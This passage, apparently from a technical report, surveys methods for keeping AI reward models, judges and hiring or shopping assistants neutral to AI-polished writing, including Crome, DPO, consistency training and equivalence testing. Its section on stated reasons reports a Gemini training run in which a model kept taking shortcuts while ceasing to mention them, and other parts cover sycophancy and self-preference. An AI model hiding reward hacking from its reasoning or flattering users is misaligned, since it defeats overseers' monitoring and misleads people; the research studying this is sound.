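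Checking so many texts by hand would be expensive, but AI can do a first pass. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, had three models compare each paraphrase of a robot's instructions with the original, and discarded it if any of them found a difference in meaning. In a sample of 210, this filter removed 24 of the 25 paraphrases that human annotators had flagged, along with 17 that they had accepted. That is reasonable for training data, since losing a good paraphrase does less harm than keeping one that changes the meaning.

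The dataset would also need tasks in which style counts, or the model might learn to ignore it everywhere. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether a model can judge style when the prompt calls for it, using sets of four answers in different styles and a prompt to suit each. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent reward model, averaged 70%. In hiring data, the equivalent would be copywriting jobs for which the better writing sample wins.

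### Crome: changing the qualities that matter

Instead of listing the features that a reward model should ignore, a developer can list those it should reward. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, built a method called Crome on this idea. It has four steps:

1. An AI names the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy and relevance.
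2. The AI rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred answer in a new training pair.
3. The method takes pairs of answers, including the new ones, and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant any more, so the pair counts as a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and Crome keeps those that it gets wrong or is unsure about.

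Pairing the answers with an unrelated question removes the need to list irrelevant features. Suppose one answer about volcanoes is accurate, long and full of bullet points, and another is wrong, short and plain. Both are useless as answers to a question about tax, but they still differ in length, layout and any other feature nobody has thought to list. Labelling them a tie teaches the model that none of those features deserves points in itself.

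Rewriting an answer to make it clearer may also make it longer, so the quality pairs alone could train a model to score longer answers higher. Including the same two answers as a tie under the unrelated question trains the model not to reward the extra length.

For a tie, the training loss is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by two points.

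Srivastava and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to name the qualities and rewrite the answers when training their reward models. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons involving answers to other questions. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B models that read two answers together and pick one. They used their own reconstruction of the reWordBench test.

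| Training | New examples like the training data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome lost about half a point on examples like its training data and gained 12.7 points on reWordBench. This is a much better tradeoff than the consistency penalty achieved on chat, though the two studies used different models and data. When the reward model scored each answer separately, Crome beat RRM by 10.9 points on safety but trailed it by 3.3 points on hard chat.

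The researchers also tried other kinds of tie. Training with no ties gave the worst average results. Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the substance of the better one while keeping its own style. Ties between an answer and its paraphrase did better than no ties but weren't the best on either test. Srivastava and colleagues think that paraphrasing can accidentally change an answer's substance, and that it doesn't produce the full range of styles a model meets in practice.

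Pairing options with an unrelated request would work well for shopping, since two toaster listings should tie for a customer who wants a tent. It would work less well for hiring, because some facts about a nurse, such as never having missed a shift, would still count in an application to be a welder.

### Can an AI name the qualities that matter?

Crome depends on the AI choosing the right qualities. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, also titled *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, includes this caveat, describing the qualities as ones that are relevant "or the oracle [the AI] deems to be".

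The gains on RewardBench suggest that Gemini's choices were good enough for general questions. When Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker AI, Gemma-3-27B, Crome still beat RRM on reWordBench, but by 3.2 points instead of 8.0. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method doesn't simply pass on the knowledge of a strong AI. But most of the lead disappeared, so the choice of AI matters a lot. The experiment can't show whether Gemma named worse qualities or wrote worse examples, because Gemma did both jobs.

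Hiring is a harder test for Crome because an AI that favours polished prose might name "professional tone" as a quality of a good warehouse worker. Crome would then create pairs in which the more polished application wins, and training on them would strengthen the bias it was supposed to remove. Similarly, the screeners that ranked AI sceptics last in the experiment by Mao and colleagues might name enthusiasm for technology.

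A simple check would catch many such errors. If the AI can improve some quality of an application without adding or changing a fact, that quality is probably presentation and belongs on the list only if the job needs it. The check would keep "five years of forklift experience" and flag "professional tone". It would be safer still to take the list from the principal, for example from the requirements in the job advertisement, and have the AI write only the examples.

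Authorship can also predict which text in a training pair is preferred. When an AI improves a person's application, the AI-written version is preferred, and when it makes the application worse, the AI-written version is rejected. Crome creates both kinds of pair, which keeps them roughly in balance, but its last step could upset that balance by keeping only the pairs a reward model gets wrong. A reward model that already favors AI prose will confidently get the first kind right and often get the second kind wrong. The remaining pairs would mostly be ones in which the AI-written text loses, which could teach the new model to mark AI prose down. A developer should therefore count how often AI-written text wins in the final dataset.

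### Methods from 2026

The closest successor to Wu and colleagues' penalty comes from robotics. Jeung and colleagues studied models that watch a robot and score its progress towards a written goal. Rewording the goal could change a verdict from failure to success, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably prevented this. Jeung and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the variance of scores across all paraphrases of a goal, which extends the idea from one paraphrase to many.

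They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, in this way. The table shows how often one paraphrase led to a verdict of failure and another to a verdict of success for the same behaviour. RoboReward-4B is a dedicated reward model that other researchers trained on robot data.

| Change to the goal | Qwen3-VL-4B | With the variance penalty | RoboReward-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 7.6% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
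| Different sentence structure | 16.8% | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Action described as a result, or the reverse | 20.0% | 5.7% | 8.6% |

The improvement over the original model is large, but RoboReward-4B achieved much of it too. Training on relevant examples may therefore explain most of the gain, and the penalty may help further with larger changes in wording. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same data with and without the penalty.

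In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) change how the reward model is trained without adding preference pairs. They train a separate program to reconstruct the question from the answer, and use its error to measure how well the answer addresses the question. The reward model's training takes this measure into account. For a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. Between a long and a short version of the same answer, the ordinary model's choices split about 75 to 25, and the new model's about 52 to 48.

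The method did slightly worse than ordinary training on safety, because a proper refusal can look as if it doesn't address the question. It could cause a different problem in hiring, where the job advertisement would serve as the question. A cover letter that closely echoes the advertisement would score well, and AI tools now produce such letters in one click.

Like Crome, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) needs no list of irrelevant features. The paper compares it with methods that target one known bias, such as length. Those could be competitive when the bias was known in advance, but the new method was consistently more robust. Its main advantage is with biases that nobody has identified. Style that suggests an AI author is a known bias, and a developer can easily produce labelled examples of it, so a targeted dataset remains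 a reasonable place to start for provenance neutrality.

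## Training the assistant's choices with preference pairs

A delegated assistant makes decisions rather than scoring texts as a reward model does, and a developer can train those decisions directly. Each training example pairs a right verdict with a wrong one on the same two options, such as two job applications. A verdict can be as short as "A", "B" or "tie". The developer knows which applicant has the stronger qualifications, and can assign the writing styles so that they give no clue to the right verdict.

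### Crossing facts with style

Suppose a screener favours AI-polished applications over plain ones. A dataset to correct this needs three kinds of comparison.

| Facts | Styles | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | One plain, one polished | Tie |
| One applicant is stronger | The stronger is plain, the weaker polished | The stronger applicant |
| One applicant is stronger | The stronger is polished, the weaker plain | The stronger applicant |

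If any of these is missing, the screener can get every training example right by following a bad rule.

| Comparisons in the dataset | Bad rule that is always right |
|---|---|
| Equal facts only | Always say "tie" |
| Stronger applicant always plain | Pick the plain text |
| Equal facts, plus stronger applicant always plain | Say "tie" if the facts match, and otherwise pick the plain text |
| Stronger applicant plain or polished, but no equal facts | Pick the stronger applicant, and use polish to choose between equals |

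When all three kinds appear in equal numbers, a screener that always outputs "tie" or always picks the plain text is right only a third of the time. The rule in the third row is right two thirds of the time.

Training only on the screener's mistakes would unbalance the dataset, which is also a risk in Crome's final filtering step. Suppose the screener makes 30 mistakes on 100 pairs in which the stronger applicant's writing is plain, and five on 100 pairs in which the stronger applicant's writing is polished. The plain text is the right answer in 30 of the 35 mistakes, or 86%. Training on them would probably overcorrect, replacing the screener's preference for AI prose with a preference for human-looking text.

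The general condition is that style should predict the right verdict no better than chance:

P(right verdict | styles of A and B) = P(right verdict).

Each application can be plain or polished, which gives four combinations of styles. Each combination should have the same proportions of wins for A, wins for B and ties, so the full design has 12 kinds of example. Some ties are between applications in the same style, because if every tie were between a plain application and a polished one, the screener could treat any difference in style as a sign of a tie.

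The balance should also hold within each type of job. Otherwise, the screener could learn to reward polish for sales jobs and penalise it for nursing jobs, even though the totals are equal. Writing jobs still need their own examples, in which the quality of the prose counts as one of the facts.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs of verdicts without a separate reward model. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives verdict y to a certain prompt, and π_ref(y) for the reference's probability. The log-ratio measures how far training has moved that verdict:

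r(y) = log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

If y⁺ is the right verdict and y⁻ the wrong one, the loss is

−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β × r(y) in place of a reward model's score. The number β controls how far the model must move from the reference to reach a low loss.

Suppose the plain applicant A is stronger, but the reference model outputs "A" 8% of the time, "B" 90% and "tie" 2%. After some training, the log-ratio is +2 for "A" and −1 for "B". With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3) ≈ 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start, when the margin was zero. Although the loss has fallen only slightly, the model now outputs "A" 59% of the time and "B" 33%, so its usual choice has changed from "B" to "A". With β = 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20, leaving much less loss for further training to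 remove.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so when there are three possible verdicts, it can fall even as the right verdict becomes less likely. Changes of −1 for "A" and −4 for "B" also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55, but "A" would fall to 3% and "B" to 2%, and the model would output "tie" 95% of the time. To prevent this, the developer should pair the right verdict with each wrong one, so that training favors "A" over "tie" as well as over "B".

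### Why ties need separate treatment

When two applicants are equal, neither "A" nor "B" is the better verdict. A developer might try labelling "A" as preferred in half of these cases and "B" in the other half, which works for a reward model, as in Crome's ties.

In DPO, the same labels preserve the screener's existing bias. The loss is lowest when the margin is zero, which means that both log-ratios are equal and the odds between "A" and "B" are the same as in the reference model. If the reference model picked the polished text 90% of the time and the plain one 8%, the solution with the lowest loss keeps those odds.

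Developers have several ways around this:

- **Make "tie" a verdict.** The developer pairs "tie" as the right verdict with "A" in one example and with "B" in another, and ordinary DPO works.
- **Use supervised training for the ties.** This trains the model to reproduce a given answer, without a rejected one. If half the answers are "A" and half are "B", the best fit is an even split, whatever the reference did.
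- **Add a penalty.** The developer can add λ[log π(A) − log π(B)]² to the loss for equal pairs, where λ sets the penalty's weight. For probabilities of 8% and 90%, the squared term is about 5.9. It is zero when the two are equally likely.

An explicit "tie" is usually the most useful to a principal, who learns that the facts don't settle the matter and can look for more evidence or draw lots. The other two suit an assistant that has to pick something. The penalty is an example of a more general proposal by Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for training language models to be consistent with themselves. They want developers to train on relations between a model's answers to related prompts, as well as judging each answer alone. One of their formulas adds a weighted consistency term to the ordinary training objective.

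Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary objective because a model can satisfy a consistency rule in useless ways, for instance by giving answers so cautious that they never contradict each other. A screener that rates every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent. Their position paper includes no test on hiring, shopping or peer review.

### DPO against prompting and steering

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compare remedies most directly in *Breaking the Mirror*. They had Llama-3.1-8B choose between its own summaries of news articles and GPT-3.5's. To determine when Llama was justified in choosing its own summary, they had three other models vote on which summary was better.

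The researchers first tried a prompt that warned Llama about self-preference, but it corrected none of the unjustified choices. They then trained Llama with DPO at β = 0.1, using the panel's choice as the preferred verdict and the other as the rejected verdict.

They also tried *steering*, which changes the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) without changing its weights. One version takes the average difference between activations in unbiased and biased choices and adds it to the activations while the model judges. Another searches for an addition that makes the desired verdict more likely. The table shows how often each method changed Llama's original choice. An ideal method would score 100% in the first column of figures and 0% in the others.

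| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering by average difference, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by search, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Steering by average difference, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Steering by search, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |

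Steering by average difference corrected 97% of the unjustified choices, but it also reversed most of the justified ones. Llama largely stopped choosing its own summaries, whether or not they were better. A test that included only the biased cases would have missed this overcorrection.

DPO was more selective, but the right choices it spoils still matter because a decent judge makes many more right choices than wrong ones. If DPO corrects 49% of the wrong choices and spoils about 10% of the right ones, it improves overall accuracy only when more than about one choice in six was wrong to start with.

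The labels are also a problem. When people checked the panel's verdicts, they agreed with 80.2% overall but with only 43.8% of those that marked a choice as unjustified self-preference. Many of the choices labeled as mistakes may therefore have been reasonable. Barzdukas and colleagues also trained on all three groups of examples and describe no separate test set, so DPO may do worse on new articles.

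The experiment makes it plausible that DPO could change a hiring assistant's choices with fewer side effects than steering. But it included no applicants, products or papers under review, its dataset didn't vary facts and style independently, and self-preference is a narrower bias than a preference for AI prose.

### FairJudge

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) came closer to the crossed design. They trained judges of chatbot answers in three stages, starting from Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Supervised training taught the models to apply a written list of criteria. DPO was then meant to reduce the effect of irrelevant influences on their verdicts. The final stage rewarded the models for reaching consistent verdicts when they scored answers singly and when they compared them.

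In the DPO data, features such as the order, length and format of the answers varied, as did the model that had supplied the material, while the meaning was meant to stay the same. The preferred judgement followed the criteria despite these changes, and the rejected one showed a bias. "Tie" was an explicit verdict, but ties made up only 3.9% of the sampled data. A judge that never gave that verdict would have been wrong on very few examples as a result, so a dataset for provenance neutrality should include far more ties.

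The 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human labels on 76.8% of the comparisons in one test, up from 69.6% for the original model. Without the DPO stage, agreement was 75.7%, so DPO accounted for only about one of the seven points gained. On the researchers' own benchmark, leaving out DPO lowered agreement from 71.5% to about 68%. That benchmark came from the same process as the training data, which may be why DPO helped more there.

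Yang and colleagues did not separately measure how much the judge favoured text from particular models, or from AI in general, so higher overall agreement could come from better judgement of the facts, less bias or both. They also tested the judge on answers to questions rather than descriptions of applicants or products. FairJudge is useful mainly as a method to adapt, with applications in place of chatbot answers and a separate test of style.

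### Training on the answer without the cue

Someone has to decide which applicant is stronger to make a preference pair. *Consistency training* avoids this by training the model on its own answer to a cleaner version of the prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested it at Google DeepMind on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer. Then they added a line in which the user favoured an incorrect option, and trained the model to give its original answer.

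A second version of the method trains the model's activations, instead of its answer, to match those from the clean prompt. Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally well in models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. The researchers also tried DPO, with the answer to the clean prompt as preferred and the answer to the altered prompt as rejected. DPO worked very well on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but was the worst of the methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results from small models, like those in *Breaking the Mirror* and FairJudge, may therefore not apply to current assistants.

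Adapting the method to hiring would require a clean prompt, but every application has some style. The closest equivalent is to put both applications in the same plain style and record the assistant's verdict. The developer then polishes the writing in one of them, keeps its facts fixed, and trains the assistant to give the same verdict. Repeating this with the other application polished would balance the design. One applicant could have more experience and the other a better degree, since nobody has to decide who is stronger. But Irpan and colleagues tested the method only on sycophancy and attempts to trick a model into answering harmful requests, so it is an inference that it would work for hiring, shopping or peer review.

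The method also depends on the quality of the clean answers. If the assistant undervalues nursing degrees when both applications are plain, it will learn to undervalue them just as much when one application is polished. Irpan and colleagues add that a model might learn to ignore relevant details. A developer therefore needs some comparisons with known right answers.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that training on answers to clean prompts, those without the cue, can worsen a fault if the answers are bad. At the UK AI Security Institute, they gave open models various faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In the models made sycophantic, the sycophancy rate rose by an average of 10.0 points with the answer-based method and 18.8 with the activation-based one, though only the second result was statistically clear. They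 attribute the difference from Google DeepMind's results to the starting models. Ordinary models mostly answer well without the cue, whereas theirs were often sycophantic even on clean prompts.

One of their tests is closer to the problem of style. They trained models on restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" tended to accompany ratings of 3 or 4, then reversed the pattern. The answer-based method reduced the resulting errors by an average of 13.2 points and the activation-based one increased them by 9.5, but neither result was statistically clear in 20 runs. For a hiring assistant, the clean prompt should remove the whole difference in style between the two applications. If one of the "clean" applications still sounds more like an AI, the assistant learns to repeat its own biased verdict.

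### Labels from AI judges

Developers often use a strong AI model to label training pairs because human labelling is slow and expensive. If that model favours polished prose, its labels can undo the balance of the dataset. Suppose the stronger applicant has the plainer prose in 100 pairs and the more polished prose in another 100. The model labels the second 100 correctly, but in 20 of the first 100 it picks the weaker applicant, whose prose is more polished. The more polished applicant is now preferred in 120 of the 200 pairs, so style predicts the label 60% of the time.

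*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a related problem, in which a judge favours models trained on the judge's own answers. The researchers trained small models on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama-3.3-70B, then had those three models judge the small ones. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student, the model trained on its answers, a win rate of 60%, and Gemini gives that student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% above the average of 50%. The leakage score for a pair of judges is the mean of this excess, calculated for each judge with its own student.

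Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini had a leakage score of 23.6%. Results varied widely between pairs of judges, and there was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama. The score was only 5.2% when the judges just chose between existing answers and the students learned from those choices through DPO, which is the setup closest to labelling job applications. Choices alone therefore seem to pass on some of a judge's taste, but much less than text the judge wrote.

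Using a related model as the judge, instead of the labelling model itself, reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. In the experiments with written answers, leakage was 8.9% when the judge was from the same series as the model that wrote the data, and 2.8% when it was from a different series by the same developer.

Part of the effect comes from style. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. But in another test against human labels, neither paraphrasing nor a warning in the prompt reduced a GPT-4 judge's bias towards its students. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples lowered the bias measure from 17.8 to 7.3.

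Li and colleagues tested general questions and writing tasks, so the figures don't estimate the bias that AI labels would introduce in hiring. Like the DBG score, the leakage score can't detect a preference for AI prose that the AI judges share.

Labels are safest when they follow from how the developer built the pair, as when Castleman and colleagues added or removed qualifications. For less clear cases, a labeller could see the lists of facts without the prose, and people could check a sample. FairJudge took its preferred judgements from a stronger AI, and *Breaking the Mirror* used a panel of AIs, so a developer adapting either to hiring should change this step. If the same AI labels the data and runs the final test, it may pass an assistant that learned a bias from its labels.

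### Leaving the stated reasons alone

A screener that explains its verdicts may write that one applicant's "professional tone" suggests competence. Penalizing such explanations in training can teach the screener to leave out the reason and keep making the same choice.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4%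 by the end.

In a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports the view that the penalty had caused it to stop mentioning them. This was one small run that did not involve Google's production models or choosing applicants. Still, a developer who penalised any mention of tone or polish in hiring decisions would create the same incentive.

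DPO can create this incentive by accident. If each verdict comes with an explanation, the loss depends on the probability of the whole text. When the preferred explanations discuss only qualifications and the rejected ones often mention style, the model can lower the loss by changing its explanations, even if it picks the same applicants. Training on short verdicts or leaving the explanation out of the loss avoids this.

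If an assistant reasons before it decides, the developer can base the reward on the final verdict alone. In FairJudge's last stage, for example, the model judges the same pair several times, and a program extracts each verdict and gives it 2 points if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then favours the judgements that scored above the group's average. If polish still appears among the reasons in the model's judgements, the developer can see where the bias remains and add more crossed comparisons of that kind.

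## Checking that neutrality holds for unfamiliar writers and tasks

An assistant trained on crossed comparisons will probably do well on more comparisons of the same kind, but employers and shoppers need it to handle unfamiliar ones too. Next year's applicants will use writing models that did not exist when the developer built the training data, and sellers will list goods that the data never covered. Such texts, writers and tasks are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the training data, and a model may treat them differently.

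Suppose a person and an AI each describe options that are equal in substance. The assistant can be considered neutral if it chooses the AI's version between 47% and 53% of the time, even when the writers, tasks and texts were not in its training. It fails if it favors or penalizes AI prose by more than this 3-point margin. If it can declare a tie, each tie counts as half a choice for each version.

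An assistant that chose at random would also satisfy this neutrality claim, so the tester needs a second claim about validity. For example, the rate at which the assistant picks the better of two unequal options should fall by no more than 2 percentage points after the training.

Training on one kind of change to a text sometimes helps with other kinds. The reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on paraphrases also lost less accuracy under other distortions, though it still lost some. But Joshi and He's models got worse at kinds of edit that were missing from their training data. A developer therefore has to test each kind of change.

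### Seven changes to test

| What is new | Example | Fault that the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AI writers | Models released after the training data describe the applicants | The assistant ignores the style of certain models only |
| Human writers | Second-language speakers and people from other professions write their own applications | The assistant penalises human prose that was rare in training |
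| The rewriter | A different model polishes the texts | The assistant has learned one rewriter's habits |
| Occupations and goods | Nurses apply after training on office jobs | Style still counts outside the training topics |
| Documents | Real résumés have gaps and odd layouts | The assistant is neutral only on tidy, invented texts |
| Length of the task | The assistant searches a shop, opens pages and buys | Style affects what the assistant reads |
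| Effort to win | A seller rewrites a listing until the assistant picks it | The assistant has preferences that ordinary texts rarely trigger |

The tests should also be new, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until a test gives good results is partly training on that test. In September 2026, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training.

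A test with a single new model could be badly misleading, because results can depend heavily on which model wrote the AI text. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, Żatuchin found that the choice of writing model alone changed the rate at which AI text won by 18 to 26 percentage points within each kind of item. Testers should use their own records to identify the origin of each text, because rewriting can make one model's text look like another's to a classifier, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues showed in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026).

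Testing with human writers who weren't in the training data is the best check for overcorrection. If all the human texts in training came from fluent crowd workers, the assistant may treat their prose and an AI's equally but still mark down a welder who writes in a second language. The tester can give each group of writers the same facts to write from, then compare every group with the same AI writers.

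Preferences also vary by subject. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) extracted rules describing which web pages an AI system favours when it answers questions from them, and labelled each rule with keywords. The rules for two collections of general questions shared 88% of their keywords, but the rules for shopping questions shared only 35% with one collection and 40% with the other. Neutrality between product listings is therefore weak evidence of neutrality between research papers.

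Real documents rarely come in pairs of equal substance, so a tester can make a pair by rewriting a real application in a different style and checking that the facts are unchanged. Both versions then keep the gaps and oddities that invented résumés lack. Using real résumés matters for testing validity as well as the effect of style, since most of the models that Castleman and colleagues tested were worse at picking the better applicant from real résumés than from generated ones.

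In longer tasks, style can bias more than one decision. A shopping assistant, for example, decides which listings to open, then which to keep, and finally which to buy. Suppose the odds favour the AI-written listing by 53 to 47 at each stage. If the odds multiply, they become (53/47)³ ≈ 1.43 to 1, and the AI-written listing wins 59% of the time. The final choice is then far outside the margin, even though each stage is only at its edge. The tester should therefore measure the whole task, and also record what the assistant opened and kept to see where any bias entered.

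A test of whether writing style affects an AI buyer's choices has to separate style from other influences on the shop page. Allouah and colleagues laid out their mock shop in two rows of four products and randomly varied position, price, ratings, reviews and badges. All three AI buyers favoured the top row, but each preferred different columns. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to 8% or 9%.

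Suppose sellers who pay for better positions also use AI to write their listings. An assistant that favours the top row would then appear to favour AI prose. Assigning positions and badges at random removes that confusion. Allouah and colleagues found strong effects of order and badges even in a plain list of product data, so switching to that format doesn't solve the problem. Instructions to ignore position made little difference in either format.

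Each test should use the answer format the assistant will use in practice, because a bias can change a score without changing a yes-or-no decision.

### Showing that a bias is small

A claim of neutrality calls for *equivalence testing*, in which the tester assumes that the bias is at least as large as a chosen margin and must gather enough evidence to rule that out. The usual significance test is unsuitable because the tester starts by assuming that the assistant is neutral, and with too little data will usually find no bias even if there is some.

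In this invented example, an assistant sees 2,000 equal-substance pairs and picks the AI's text in 51% of them. A 90% interval for the true rate is

p ± 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed rate and n the number of pairs. This gives 49.2% to 52.8%. The whole interval lies between 47% and 53%, so the assistant passes. With the same 51% from only 400 pairs, the interval is 46.9% to 55.1%, and the assistant fails.

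An ordinary significance test would find no bias in the 400 pairs, because 50% is well inside the interval. But so is 55%, which would mean that people who used AI won 55 ties for every 45 won by those who didn't. The sample was too small to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 55%.

The method uses a 90% confidence interval because it combines two tests at the 5% level. One rules out a true rate of 47% or less, and the other rules out 53% or more. An assistant whose true rate is exactly 53% would pass at most about one time in twenty.

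A neutral assistant can also fail because the test has too few pairs. With 400 pairs, even an observed rate of exactly 50% would give an interval of 45.9% to 54.1%, which is too wide for any assistant to realistically pass. A perfectly neutral assistant would pass about 70% of the time with 2,000 pairs and 90% with 3,000.

The principal should set the margin before seeing any results, or they will be tempted to pick one that the assistant meets. A margin of 3 points allows AI users to win up to 530 of every 1,000 ties, 60 more than everyone else. That may be tolerable for a shopper choosing a toaster. An employer whose screener reads a million applications might want a narrower margin, but halving the margin takes about four times as many pairs.

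### Counting writers instead of pairs

The calculation for 2,000 pairs treated every pair as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose they came from eight AI models, none of them used in training, with 250 pairs for each. The assistant picked the AI's text at these rates:

45%, 47%, 49%, 50%, 52%, 53%, 55%, 57%.

The average is still 51%, but the rates have a spread (standard deviation) of 4 points. Treating each writer as one observation gives the interval

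m ± t × s/√k,

where m is the average, s the spread and k the number of writers. For eight writers, the multiplier t is 1.895. The interval is now 48.3% to 53.7%, and the assistant fails.

| How the tester counts the evidence | Average | 90% interval | Inside 47% to 53%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 separate pairs | 51% | 49.2% to 52.8% | Yes |
| 400 separate pairs | 51% | 46.9% to 55.1% | No |
| Eight writers with a spread of 4 points | 51% | 48.3% to 53.7% | No |

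The writer is the right unit of analysis because the claim concerns models whose writing the assistant hasn't seen. An interval that treats the 2,000 pairs as separate accounts for how the result might change with other applicants, but not with eight other models. If the assistant happens to favor one model's prose, that preference will shift all 250 of that model's pairs in the same direction, so they provide much less evidence about a new model than 250 pairs from 250 different models would.

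Żatuchin found in data from Laurito and colleagues that results can depend on the particular combination of writer and judge. For products, the variance between combinations, after allowing for each writer's and judge's average tendencies, was 3.7 times what random sampling predicts. It was 7.4 times for films but only 1.1 times for papers.

More pairs per writer would help up to a point. With 250 pairs each, chance alone would produce a spread of about 3.2 points, which leaves about 2.5 points for real differences between the writers, since the squares of the two add up to roughly the square of 4. With unlimited pairs, the interval would shrink to about 49.3% to 52.7% and the assistant would pass, but narrowing it further would require more writers. Thirteen writers with the original average and spread would also pass, but narrowly. This fits Żatuchin's power analysis, in which adding models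 helped more than adding trials.

The average can be good even when the results for particular writers are not. If writers really vary by 2.5 points around 51%, about a quarter of new ones will fall outside the 47% to 53% range. The tester should publish the result for each writer, and the principal may want to set a second, wider range that every writer's result must fall within.

Eight models from two developers may have similar styles, so they provide less evidence about an unfamiliar model than eight from different developers. The same applies to human writers, rewriters and occupations. For example, thousands of pairs from three occupations give little evidence about a fourth occupation.

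### Sellers and applicants who adapt

The intervals above apply to writers who don't know how the assistant chooses. A seller with money at stake will try to find out. In the rewriting experiment by Allouah and colleagues, the AI that rewrote a product's description had access to the buyer's choices from 200 visits to the mock shop. The buyer then made another 200 visits with the products in the same positions.

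The resulting gains were concentrated in six of the 24 combinations of buyer and product category:

| AI buyer | Product | Gain in share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | iPhone cover | 23.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Mousepad | 21.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Office lamp | 16.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Toilet paper | 15.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | iPhone cover | 9.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Toothpaste | 9.0 points |

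At the usual 5% level, chance would produce about one significant result in 24, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance. They also suggest that an average over many products can hide a few large weaknesses, which a seller can look for. This was one attempt by one seller, and Allouah and colleagues point out that repeated attempts, or rewriting by many sellers at once, could make the effect larger or smaller.

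Wu, Zhong and colleagues automated the search for a system's preferences. For each question, they gave a search engine five web pages and measured each page's visibility, meaning how much of the answer cited it and how early. A language model then compared the most and least visible pages and explained the difference. From tens of thousands of these comparisons, the researchers drew up a short list of rules, and a language model rewrote pages to follow them.

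With an engine built on Gemini, rewriting a page raised its visibility from 20% to 44% on research questions and from 18% to 34% on shopping questions. An equal split between five pages would give each 20%. Some of the rewriting rules require fuller coverage or step-by-step instructions, which a reader may reasonably want, so these gains aren't a measure of bias. Rewriting only for fluency, which is closer to a pure change of style, raised visibility to 28% on research questions and 23% on shopping questions.

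The rules were similar across engines. The researchers compared the keywords for engines built on small models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For each pair, they divided the number of shared keywords by the number that appeared for either engine, and the overlap was 79% to 84%. The lists were probably short (15 shared keywords out of 19 would give 79%), so one keyword could shift the figure by about five points. Still, rules learned from Gemini also raised visibility on the other two engines, though each engine's own rules worked best.

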